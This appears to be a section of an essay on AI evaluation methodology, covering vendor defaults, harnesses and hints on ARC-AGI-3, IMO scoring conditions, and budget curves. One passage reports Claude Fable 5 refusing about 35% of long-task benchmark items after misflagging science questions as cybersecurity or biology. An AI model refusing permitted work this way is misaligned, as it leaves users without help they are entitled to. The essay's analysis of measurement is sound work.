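### Defaults that the vendor can change

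The company that sells a model chooses the product's defaults and can change them without notice. It may shorten the model's reasoning to save money, rewrite the system prompt, or send some requests to a different model. A score measured in March may then be wrong in April, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Critics of the ordinary-use standard can fairly object that it makes "what the model can do" depend on a business decision.

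Defenders of this approach can reply that a test of a product should go out of date when the product changes, because what users receive has changed too. If a company shortens the model's reasoning and the product starts to fail at tax returns, people who relied on it for tax returns are worse off, and a test that ignored the change would mislead them.

Claude Fable 5 is a hard case for both sides. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators found it refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over mid-task. The notice of the switch appeared in a separate log, not in the response. The evaluators reported results both for the tasks Fable 5 did alone and for a mixture that included Opus 4.8's work.

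Someone deciding whether to pay for the service should look at the mixture. But the mixture doesn't measure Fable 5 itself. If Anthropic made the filter stricter, it would be strange to say that Fable 5 had become worse at science. The defenders' reply works well for claims about a product but less well for claims about a model, which is what people usually mean when they ask whether "the model" can do something.

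The ordinary-use standard gives a clear reason to reject some published scores. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. TNW, citing Fortune, reported that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for that model, and that the company was looking into reverting it. The 11.5% may well be good evidence of what the weights can produce, which a safety tester would want to know, but a customer would not get that performance.

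Ordinary users also differ in their expertise and their setups. Bean's participants were untrained members of the public, and doctors using the same chatbots might have given fuller descriptions and recognised the right answer. An average over all users would describe neither group well. A developer still using OpenAI's older interface in July 2026 and a colleague using Codex were both ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the colleague's setup kept the model's reasoning by default.

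Under this standard, a test of the older setup would have correctly measured how the model performed for that developer. But it would not have shown that two documented settings could nearly triple the score on a task like ARC-AGI-3, which is probably the most useful thing to know for someone about to give up on the model.

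## The case for giving no credit for task-specific help

The two settings that OpenAI changed on ARC-AGI-3 gave GPT-5.6 Sol no information about the games. A tester could also have raised the score by telling the model how to play. Under the no-help standard, the tester deserves the credit for that increase, because a score obtained with the strategy in the prompt partly measures the skill of the person who wrote the prompt.

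### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The theory behind this view comes from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which separates being good at a task from being good at learning new ones. In people the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably learn many other things too. But a chess program can get its skill from its programmers.

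Chollet imagines an engineer who solves a puzzle from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program. The program solves the puzzle, but the only intelligence at work is the engineer's. Chollet says the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

Training data can have the same effect. Suppose a program stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and plays by looking up the stored situation most like the current one. With enough data it could play well, but it would be useless at a game it had no data for. Chollet calls this "buying" skill, either with priors (knowledge the system starts with) or with experience.

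Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the task differs from what the system and its developers have dealt with before. Putting a strategy in the prompt may increase skill, but it also makes the task less new to the system and adds to the knowledge it starts with. To use made-up figures, if the prompt doubles skill, halves the difficulty and doubles the starting knowledge, the result is half what it was.

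The 2019 paper is about hard-coded rules and training data, but a page of instructions is also knowledge that a person supplies for the task. The definition measures information by the length of the shortest program that could produce it, and no general method can compute that length. A tester therefore can't simply deduct the value of a hint from a score, and the practical alternative is to give no hints.

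*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue about Chollet's proposed definition of intelligence. One speaker accepts that efficiency at acquiring skills is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

Chollet concedes that performance on a task is the right measure if that task is all anyone wants from the system, and this point matters more for the dispute over prompts. A company that needs a model to sort invoices can write as many instructions as it likes and judge the model by the sorted invoices. The company would be wrong only if it inferred that the model could take on an unfamiliar job without such instructions.

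### The rule for ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize turned this reasoning into a testing rule in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical paper on the puzzle games. Every model gets the same system prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The other three sentences tell the model to reply with an exact action and explain that the last action in the reply will take effect and that the whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The prompt doesn't explain any game or suggest a strategy. People who tried the games for ARC Prize got no task-specific instructions either.

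ARC Prize wants to keep two kinds of overfitting out of its official scores:

- Task-specific overfitting happens when the people who build a system know the very games on which someone will test it. As an extreme example, ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made.
- Domain-specific overfitting happens when people prepare a system for games of this kind in general, for example by training it on thousands of imitations or by giving it strategies that suit most of them.

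Keeping the official games secret largely prevents the first kind, since nobody can write instructions for a game they haven't seen. Secrecy doesn't prevent the second kind, such as "try each button once and note what changes", which would help with almost any of the games, so ARC Prize also has to control the prompt. METR's rule against task-specific hints has much the same effect.

The rule leaves some unclear cases. The sentence about replies carrying over is a mild hint to write notes. ARC Prize gave models no tools at launch, but it accepted that a company might run tools behind its own API, where testers couldn't see them. ARC Prize now declares any tools it turns on.

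### What the Duke harness did for Claude Opus 4.6

ARC Prize's main evidence for the rule comes from tests before the launch. It had researchers build general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model search the record of its earlier moves with Python code, so the model didn't have to keep every screen in its context window.

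On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

ARC Prize concluded from TR87 that neither the text format nor the model's ability to perceive the screens was holding it back. The result does show that the text contained enough information. But a model that can run code doesn't have to read a grid of 4,096 characters directly, as the bare model does. The same Duke team's later prompt, published in full in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tells the model to process the screens with code because reading them directly "can introduce precision errors". Perception may therefore have been part of the bare model's problem.

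ARC Prize also concluded that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. TR87 and BP35 are odd evidence for this, because neither is among the three games that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper names as the researchers' targets. If the researchers hadn't seen TR87, the 97.1% is an example of a harness carrying over very well. The two results do show that the benefit can be extremely uneven, since anyone who judged the combination of model and harness by TR87 would have been completely wrong about BP35.

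Two games can't show how common either outcome is, especially as ARC Prize picked them to illustrate a split between very high and very low scores. Luck may also have played a part, since Fox and colleagues later found that results varied a lot between runs. In their new harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% on the public games, but 60.1% if they counted only the best of five runs on each game.

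A differently designed harness from the company Symbolica later produced much the same split with Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that BP35 was hard for that model and not just a bad match for Duke's harness. A stronger model, Claude Fable 5, then made progress on the game. It averaged 97.4% over the 25 public games in the Duke team's new harness, counting the better result where the team ran a game twice. No game can count for more than 100%, so even with perfect scores on the other 24, the model must have scored at least 35% on BP35.

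### Strategy or memory?

The comparison on TR87 also doesn't show which part of the harness caused the difference. ARC Prize credits a "handcrafted strategy", but the harness also gave the model a searchable memory and the ability to run code. If those caused most of it, the 97.1% is weaker evidence that the researchers' knowledge of the games helped.

Fox's team tested this more directly with PRO-LONG, the new harness. They compared two versions of an agent that could write and run code. Both got the same few strategy hints, such as to look for connected shapes and form testable guesses about which one is the player, a wall or a goal. Only one version had a complete log of the game so far. The log raised the average score by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Since both versions had the same hints, the hints can't explain the gain.

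A log isn't much use if the model can't search it efficiently. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search them for patterns, and 38.3% when it could run Python as well. Adding tools for writing and editing files raised the score to the full 41.2%.

Long instructions seem to have added little. WorldModeler, a rival harness, has a prompt of about 600 lines, with instructions to write a simulator of each game and keep it up to date. With GPT-5.5 it scored 45.1%, about four points more than PRO-LONG, whose prompt has around 30 lines. WorldModeler also uses images and helper agents, so those four points may not come from the longer prompt. In the game m0r0, PRO-LONG's agent wrote a simulator without being instructed to, used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves, and scored 100% in all five runs.

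A complete log would help with almost any long task, and Fox's team also got large gains from one in the dungeon game NetHack. This makes a log more like the retained reasoning in OpenAI's products than like a strategy guide. A strict ban on harnesses excludes both logs and strategy guides, but the complaint that the score measures whoever wrote the help applies only to strategy guides.

### The dispute over Symbolica's score

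The best-known argument about the rule began on 25 March 2026, the day ARC Prize launched the games. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 36.08% on the public games using the company's harness, at a cost of $1,005. The model cleared 113 of 182 levels and finished seven of the 25 games. Symbolica put the model's score without the harness at 0.25%, at a cost of $8,900. ARC Prize had not verified the 36.08% score.

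In Symbolica's harness, one copy of the model acts as a manager and never interacts with the game directly. It delegates to four kinds of helper, called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver, which share a database of hypotheses and findings.

The argument took place on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv pointed out that the harness disqualified the score from the official leaderboard, but also reported that its developers denied it was specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told people to read the prompts, which Symbolica had published with its code. Another commenter, cxdorn, had worked on early versions of Agentica, the toolkit Symbolica used, but not on this project. They said that the toolkit is general, but that the instructions for any application are naturally specific to it. According to cxdorn, Symbolica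 wanted to see how well an agent would do with a good interface to the games, "short of telling the agent any solutions".

These positions are mostly compatible. A general toolkit can include prompts written for one benchmark, and those prompts can be specific to the benchmark without giving away the answer to any game. ARC Prize would call this domain-specific overfitting, which is enough to keep a score off the official leaderboard.

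The helpers' names support Chollet's side. ARC Prize designed the games to test whether a system will explore, build a model of how the game works, set itself a goal and plan how to reach it. A harness with an explorer and a theorist already has some of those decisions built in. Still, the model had to find out what each game's controls did and how to win, which was probably most of the work.

Nobody in the thread measured how much of the 36% came from the instructions. The Duke team's results suggest that much of Symbolica's design was unnecessary. Fox and colleagues rescored Symbolica's runs under newer scoring rules and got 39.0%. Their own harness, with a short prompt and no helpers, scored 42.4% with the same model. But that prompt is also specific to ARC-AGI-3, so neither score would meet the no-help standard.

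Commenters also complained that Symbolica had used the public games, which ARC Prize didn't intend for evaluation and described at the time as easier than the private ones. ARC Prize now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones it uses for official scores, so that part of the complaint looks weaker. But anyone who builds a harness can still study the public games first.

ARC Prize lists results of this kind separately. Preparing a system for the games doesn't guarantee a good result. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a system with nine skills extracted from competition logs scored 12.3% on the public games. Another, which collected confirmed knowledge in a single memory file, scored 43.9% at about a quarter of the cost. The two systems may have used different models, so the gap isn't a fair comparison of their designs.

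### People get instructions too

One objection is that people rarely learn without help. An accountant who learned about depreciation from a textbook can still do accounts, and nobody gives the credit to the textbook's author. It therefore seems unfair to deny a model credit because it was given a page of instructions.

Chollet's definition of intelligence allows for instruction but takes into account how much is needed. Someone who can do a job after ten minutes of explanation learns more efficiently than someone who needs a month. By that reasoning, using instructions well is part of intelligence, and a test that gives no instructions can't measure that ability.

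The standard is probably defensible only if it means that people and models should get the same help. ARC Prize comes close to this by not giving a strategy to either. A tester could just as well give both the same page of advice and compare how much each improves.

Treating people and models the same is hard because people bring a lifetime of experience to the test. ARC Prize tries to limit this advantage by avoiding resemblances to existing games and relying only on basic notions, such as that objects persist and can collide. It also takes account of advantages that models have over people. When it ran GPT-6 Astra in the Duke team's harness, it attributed the results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

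### When the help becomes part of the model

Useful help tends to be built into later models. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives chain of thought as an example. Outside researchers first applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI developed it internally and released it in 2024 as part of its o1 model. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too.

A tester who applies the no-help standard can judge the same technique differently at different times. In 2022, a strict tester could have treated written-out reasoning as something the researchers had added. Now the model writes out its reasoning unprompted, so the tester counts it as the model's own.

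That seems right for a general technique, because the model can now use it on new tasks without help. It is more troubling when the knowledge is specific to a test. A company could train a model on thousands of imitation ARC games, and the official prompt would still contain no help. Under Chollet's definition, that training would count against the model just as a hint does, but outside testers, who can read a prompt, usually can't inspect the training data.

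ARC Prize has seen signs of this in its older puzzles, which represent colours as numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used 3 for green and 6 for magenta in its reasoning. Those are the correct codes, but the prompt didn't give them or mention ARC-AGI. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC data. One commenter on Symbolica's announcement similarly worried that publishing the harness's prompt might let future models learn from it.

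Newer models have made the original argument for outside help less pressing. At launch, the best official score was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% in the Standard harness, still with no strategy from ARC Prize. Because the games were hidden, the model is unlikely to have memorised solutions, though it may have been trained on similar games. The low scores in March were a poor guide to what models would soon do without help, and the 97.1% on TR87 was an early sign that models were closer to doing this than those scores suggested.

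Models can now write much of the help themselves. In the Duke team's harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to solve the maze in the game tu93. It then added rules for combat, a model of the moving patrols, and a script that checked its predictions against what happened. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system in which the model rewrites its own prompt and saves reusable skills as it plays. In earlier tests on two Pokémon games, the system started without hand-made tools or game-specific software.

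After a few hours of play, such a prompt may contain as much strategy as one written by a researcher. Under the no-help standard, the model still gets credit because no person supplied the strategy. A tester who finds a page of game tactics in the context window has to find out who wrote it before deciding whether the score counts.

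## The case for stating the conditions instead of a single verdict

A tester who finds a page of game tactics in a model's context window can report the score with the page, the score without it, and who wrote the page, without having to decide whether the first score counts. On the stated-conditions standard, that is a complete answer, because the question "can the model do X?" is incomplete without the prompt, the budget and the help the model gets. ARC Prize does something similar when it publishes separate scores for its two harnesses.

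### What "can" leaves out

Claims about what people can do are ambiguous in the same way. A concert pianist on a train can play the piano in one sense, because the pianist has the skill, but can't in another, because the train has no piano. Philosophers say that the pianist has the general ability but lacks the specific one, meaning the ability to play in those circumstances. An orchestra looking for a soloist cares about the general ability, while a passenger who wants some music cares about the specific one.

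In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he could speak Finnish, in the sense that an ape can't, because he had the right vocal tract and brain for it. In another sense he couldn't, because he had never learned the language. In his view, to say that someone can do something is to say that doing it is compatible with certain facts, and speakers often don't say which facts they mean. When people say what a language model can do, they nearly always hold the weights fixed, but they disagree about whether to also hold the prompt, the harness and the budget fixed.

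An older idea, the conditional analysis, goes back to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. On this analysis, a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. This explains why a sleeping pianist can still play. But consider someone who is too afraid of spiders to try to pick one up. They would succeed if they tried, yet it seems wrong to say that they can do it. A model trained to refuse a request raises a similar problem, and it is also unclear what "trying" means for a model.

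The philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapted the conditional analysis to machine-learning models by replacing "trying" with something a tester can check. On their account, a model has an ability if, under some set of background conditions, it succeeds reliably across many instances of the task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. The way the prompt is written is one such condition.

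The tester checks the "directed at the task" part by changing the input. The output should change if the edit matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't. Suppose a prompt tells the model to reply "84" to everything and then asks for 51 + 33. The reply will be correct. But if the tester changes 51 to 52 and the model still replies "84", it wasn't adding, so the first reply is no evidence that it can add.

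Suppose the prompt contains a hard problem and the hint "try induction", which means proving the first case and then showing that each case leads to the next. The model writes a correct proof. If the tester changes the problem but keeps the hint, the proof changes to suit the new problem, while the argument stays the same if the tester only rewords the problem. The output passes the test, so the success counts. A model that copied a finished proof from its prompt would fail, because it would keep copying the old proof after the problem changed.

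The reliability requirement excludes some hints, such as "Try induction", which is little use on most geometry problems and so can't support a claim about olympiad problems in general. But Harding and Sharadin let the prompt depend on the problem in any way, so someone could read each problem, pick a promising method and add it as a hint. A person would then have chosen every method, but if the model solved nearly every problem, Harding and Sharadin would still credit it with the ability to solve olympiad problems, while METR and ARC Prize would not.

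So the account deals well with copying but doesn't settle how to treat hints. Its general definition is close to the best-prompt standard, because a model counts as having an ability if it succeeds under even one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin also allow for abilities specific to a deployment, where the tester holds fixed whatever will be fixed in use. For example, a model might be able to solve olympiad problems in a deployment where a mathematician suggests the method, but not in one where nobody does.

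*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) builds the conditions into its definition more explicitly. By this definition, a model has a capability if its average score, over a range of questions and prompts, is well above some baseline. If one prompt in ten gives 90% accuracy and the other nine give 10%, the average is 18%. With a baseline of 50%, the model lacks the capability, although it may have it by Harding and Sharadin's definition.

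*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) similarly specifies what help a model gets. It defines the model's capability at one step of a task separately for when the model is given nothing, correct results from the earlier steps, or wrong ones. Suppose a model has to read two numbers from a chart and add them. If it fails by itself but succeeds when the tester supplies the numbers, its problem is reading the chart, which a single verdict of "can't do it" would not show.

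### Tao's contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Contestants work alone with pen and paper, and have four and a half hours on each of two days. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had scored 35 of the 42 points, the threshold for a gold medal.

The two companies had worked under different conditions. OpenAI said that its experimental model had kept to the students' time limits and used no tools, and that three former medallists had graded the proofs. Google DeepMind had the contest's own coordinators grade an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. It had given the model extra training on mathematics, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and general tips on approaching IMO problems. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's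 score. But in a statement quoted by The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, he said that the IMO couldn't verify the companies' methods, how much computing they had used, or whether people had helped.

The mathematician Terence Tao, himself a former gold medallist, responded that it is tempting to see AI capability as "a singular quantity", with each task either within reach or not. Tao thought that capability could vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help a system gets and with how people report its results. To illustrate this, he imagined changing the rules for the students:

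- They get several days for each problem.
- The team leader, often a professional mathematician, rewrites the problems in a form that is easier to work with.
- They can use calculators, algebra software, proof checkers, textbooks and the internet.
- The six members of a team work on the same problem together and share their dead ends.
- The leader suggests promising approaches and steps in when a student spends too long on a bad one.
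- All six hand in solutions, and the leader submits only the best.
- If nobody finds a good solution, the leader quietly withdraws the team, and no one hears that it took part.

The students still write every solution, yet Tao judged that a student or team who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules might reliably reach gold under some of these changes. Each change has a counterpart in AI testing. For example, more days correspond to more computing, and the leader's suggestions correspond to hints in the prompt. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* made the same comparison for "best-of-n", in which a model writes several solutions and picks one to submit.

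The last item affects only which results the public hears about, while the others help students solve problems. Even with a full description of a winning team's conditions, readers wouldn't know how many other teams had withdrawn. Tao therefore declined to comment on any company's self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, quoted Tao's whole thread and accepted the objections as valid, but thought they mattered mainly for comparing systems of roughly similar strength. Give 99.99% of high school students nearly all of this help, Mowshowitz argued, and they would still almost always score zero. (He left out internet searches, formal proof assistants and hints so clear that they would earn a point by themselves.)

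Extra time helps someone who is close to solving a problem much more than someone who has no idea where to start. The claim that these systems are far better at olympiad problems than most students is probably true under any of Tao's rules, but whether they perform at the level of a gold medallist may depend on which rules applied.

### Two reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The two companies used different systems, so their results can't show how much the conditions mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model that Google sold to the public, allows a better comparison because two research groups tested it on the same six problems.

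*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new competitions soon after the problems appear, before they can enter the training data. It runs every model with the settings its company recommends, without further tuning. For the IMO, each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the most promising one, which human experts graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, or about 13 of the 42 points, which was not enough for a bronze medal.

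Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported that the same model solved five of the six problems. They put it through a series of steps:

1. The model writes a solution, following a prompt that stresses rigour over getting the final answer.
2. It reviews its own work and tries to improve it.
3. With a different prompt, it acts as an examiner and lists critical errors and gaps in the argument.
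4. In an optional step, it reviews the list and removes complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.

The software accepts a solution only if it passes the examiner's check five times, and discards it if serious faults keep coming back. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure several times on a problem if necessary. They turned off web search, code and all other tools.

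This helped partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro could think for at most 32,768 tokens per request. Huang and Yang found that it almost always used up this allowance on the first draft, and that the drafts were generally poor. The second step gave it a new allowance to continue. The MathArena procedure also used a lot of computing, but it started from scratch 32 times, and no attempt could build on another.

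By a rough calculation, the pipeline didn't always need a larger budget than 32 separate solutions. A solution that passed at once would take seven requests (a draft, an improvement and five checks), or at most about 230,000 thinking tokens. Thirty-two separate solutions with the same limit per request could take over a million. Difficult problems needed more rounds and restarts, so the pipeline's total may still have been higher.

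The prompts in the first version of Huang and Yang's report, from July 2025, included hints about method, a weakness that Tao's list would have exposed. They suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry (working with coordinates) for Problem 2, the kind of suggestions Tao's team leader makes. Under METR's rules, a failure without these hints would have counted as a real failure.

By October, Huang and Yang had removed the hints from the solver prompt. They told the model to be rigorous, be honest about incomplete solutions and follow a certain layout, but didn't recommend any method. They again reported five of six, and got the same result with Grok-4 and GPT-5. The hints had therefore probably saved some searching rather than supplied an idea the model could never have found.

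There is better evidence from another contest held after Huang and Yang had published their code, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC). MathArena tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on it both alone and with the pipeline. Since the code was already public, its prompts can't have contained hints written for those problems. The four results for the one model are:

| Contest | Conditions | Score | Standing |
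|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | Model picks the best of its own 32 solutions | 31.6% | No medal |
| IMO | Huang and Yang's pipeline | 85.7% | Gold |
| IMC | Model alone | 57.7% | 92nd |
| IMC | Huang and Yang's pipeline | 94.5% | 3rd, against 434 human contestants |

The pipeline added 54 percentage points on the IMO and 37 on the IMC. The IMC comparison is the more trustworthy of the two because one outside group made both measurements, whereas Huang and Yang reported the higher IMO score themselves. (The 85.7% corresponds to 36 of 42 points; five complete solutions alone would be 35.)

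The choice of problems is also a condition. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that the 2025 exam had only one hard problem, by the ratings of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The exam usually has two, so a system that could solve everything except hard problems might have solved four of the six problems in a typical year and missed the gold.

Huang and Yang concluded that existing models already had strong mathematical abilities, and that a pipeline was essential to turn those abilities into rigorous proofs. Someone who holds the best-prompt standard would agree and say Gemini 2.5 Pro could have won gold all along. But a student who pasted a problem into the Gemini app in July 2025 would have got something closer to one of the poor first drafts. The table supports both statements, and adding "really can" or "really can't" to either would not help anyone predict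 a new result.

Later systems made checking and revising part of their design. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists several, including Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that has separate parts for writing, checking and revising proofs. Aletheia moved on from olympiad problems to research mathematics. Some harnesses also use other companies' models. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes an entrant built on a ChatGPT model that could consult a "council" including Claude and Gemini when it was stuck. It got the best score in the test, six or seven out of ten, at a significant cost. Crediting that score to the ChatGPT model without mentioning the council would be misleading.

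### Ability as a curve

A July 2026 note from METR expresses the stated-conditions view mathematically for one condition, the budget. It describes a model by a function s(x), where x is the money, tokens or time spent on a task and s is the resulting score. A person who could do the same task also has a curve. A typical benchmark result is a single point on the model's curve, the score at the budget the tester chose.

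One point is enough if the curve flattens early. If a model scores 70% for $1 and 71% for $1,000, a reader who knows only the $1 result has missed very little. But one point is inadequate if the curve was still rising when the tester stopped.

Take two made-up models whose percentage scores depend on the dollars spent per task:

Model A: s(x) = 50 + 5 log₁₀ x

Model B: s(x) = 35 + 20 log₁₀ x

At $1 per task, A leads B by 50% to 35%. They tie at $10, and at $100 B leads by 75% to 60%. A tester who reports only the $1 scores may report them accurately but still misleads readers about which model to use for expensive work. The tester has left out the slope, which is how much each model's score rises with each tenfold increase in spending.

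METR reviews several other ways to reduce the curve to one number. A tester can report the score at which the curve levels off, if it does, or the cost of reaching a fixed score. Another option is the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which the model does at least as well as a person given the same amount. METR thinks models tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones for most tasks today, so the horizon is roughly the budget above which a person becomes the better choice. But it has no finite value if the model is better at every budget.

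The curve depends on conditions other than spending. METR notes that choosing the best of several answers is a method of elicitation, so the best-of-32 procedure and Huang and Yang's pipeline give Gemini 2.5 Pro two different curves. The curve may also depend on what the model is told about its budget, just as a worker who expects a week for a task will start it differently from one who expects a day.

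Models also don't always use their full budget. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours to train a small language model for a benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some of OpenAI's coding models stopped after about two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. These models were in effect tested with a budget of about three hours, not the ten the testers stated.

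### Longer tasks need larger budgets

The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in its set of short cybersecurity challenges only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. Under a lower token limit, the agents would have appeared unable to solve them.

AISI also compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. It used 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship was roughly

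tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵇ, with b between 0.7 and 1.0

so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. There was a lot of variation around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

This makes a fixed limit misleading, because it cuts off the longest tasks and leaves the short ones alone. The results then look as if the model can't do long tasks. In one simulated attack on a computer network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model it tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester with a limit of 2.5 million would have recorded a failure every time.

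AISI then estimated the length of cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated trend of progress across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from extra tokens.

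Using more tokens doesn't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. That fits the olympiad results, where the examiner's prompt gave the model a way to find its own mistakes.

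### When someone needs a yes or no

People who have to make yes-or-no decisions can't base them on a curve. A company must decide whether to buy a model, and a regulator must decide whether to allow its release. To them, "it depends on the conditions" can sound like a refusal to answer.

The usual reply is that the decision determines which conditions to use. Suppose tokens cost $10 per million, so 2.5 million cost $25 and 50 million cost $500. A company that wants to run thousands of routine security checks, each worth about $30 to it, should judge the model by the smaller budget. A government worried about criminals should use the larger one, since a gang that hopes to steal millions of dollars will readily spend $500. The company may then correctly conclude that the model can't do a task that would take a person eight hours, while the government correctly concludes that the same model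 can.

A buyer can use the same reasoning to pick a model. METR describes a way to weigh the value of a score against the cost of reaching it. Suppose the scores of models A and B are their chances of completing a task. If a completed task is worth $100, the best plan is to spend about $2 per task on A or $9 on B, and A has the higher expected gain, about $50 against $45. If a completed task is worth $1,000, the best budgets rise to about $22 and $87, and B has the higher expected gain, $651 against $545. The buyer can get a definite answer in each case, but only by knowing what a completed task is worth.

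This reply works less well when nobody knows which conditions will apply. A company that releases a model to the public makes one decision that covers millions of users with different budgets and skills. Tokens also tend to get cheaper, so an attack that costs $500 on release day may cost $50 two years later. The company has to pick the conditions that worry it most, which still requires deciding how much effort a tester should assume an attacker will make.

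Reporting results for every combination of conditions is also impractical. Even if each of the seven changes on Tao's list were either on or off, there would be 128 combinations to test at a single budget. Testers have to choose a few, and a company can choose the ones that make its model look best while describing them accurately. A reader of such a report would know how the model got its score, but not how it would have done under the conditions the company left out.

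## Do examples in a prompt teach a skill or call one up?

Worked examples can greatly affect a published score. In tests by Kojima's team, eight of them raised text-davinci-002's score on the MultiArith word problems from 17.7% to 93.0%. If the examples only showed the model what sort of answer the researchers wanted, it could already solve such problems, and crediting it with the higher score does no harm. If the model learned how to solve the problems from the examples, part of the credit belongs to the people who wrote those examples. The difference matters under the no-help standard but not under the best-prompt standard.

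### Examples as a way of naming the task

Early evidence, from models long since replaced, suggested that examples mostly tell a model which of its existing skills to use. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3 models translate French into English. OpenAI had found that GPT-3 translated much better with examples, and many people concluded that it was learning from them. Reynolds and McDonell doubted this because a few sentence pairs contain very little French.

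They tried a plainer prompt that put the French sentence after "French:" and left the model to continue after "English:". They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Curie, a GPT-3 model, scored 18.7 with OpenAI's prompt and no examples, and 27.9 with ten examples. With the plainer prompt, it scored 33.3 without examples and 33.4 with ten. A single example lowered the score to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story.

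Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the examples had served for "task location", meaning they pointed the model to something it had already learned. They tested only this one task in detail. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples for what was probably the same model, higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell got. However, when they reran OpenAI's prompts with Curie, the scores were also lower than OpenAI's figures.

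In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on 26 datasets with six models, including GPT-3. A typical prompt contained 16 examples, such as reviews labelled positive or negative. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, so that a glowing review might be labelled negative, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models.

Other changes lowered scores more. Using random English words as labels reduced them by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label directly. Replacing the reviews with unrelated sentences reduced them by 3 to 16 points for most of the models tested. Examples that didn't pair text with a label worked about as well as no examples, or worse. The examples apparently helped by showing what the inputs looked like, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out.

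Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn, though. With two possible labels, about half the random ones are right by chance and the rest don't follow any other rule, so even a good learner would ignore the labels.

Min and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh on examples with written-out reasoning. Wrong equations in the reasoning lowered scores less than expected, but reasoning taken from a different problem lowered them significantly. Examples like those for MultiArith may therefore work partly by showing the model how to lay out its reasoning.

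### Flipped labels

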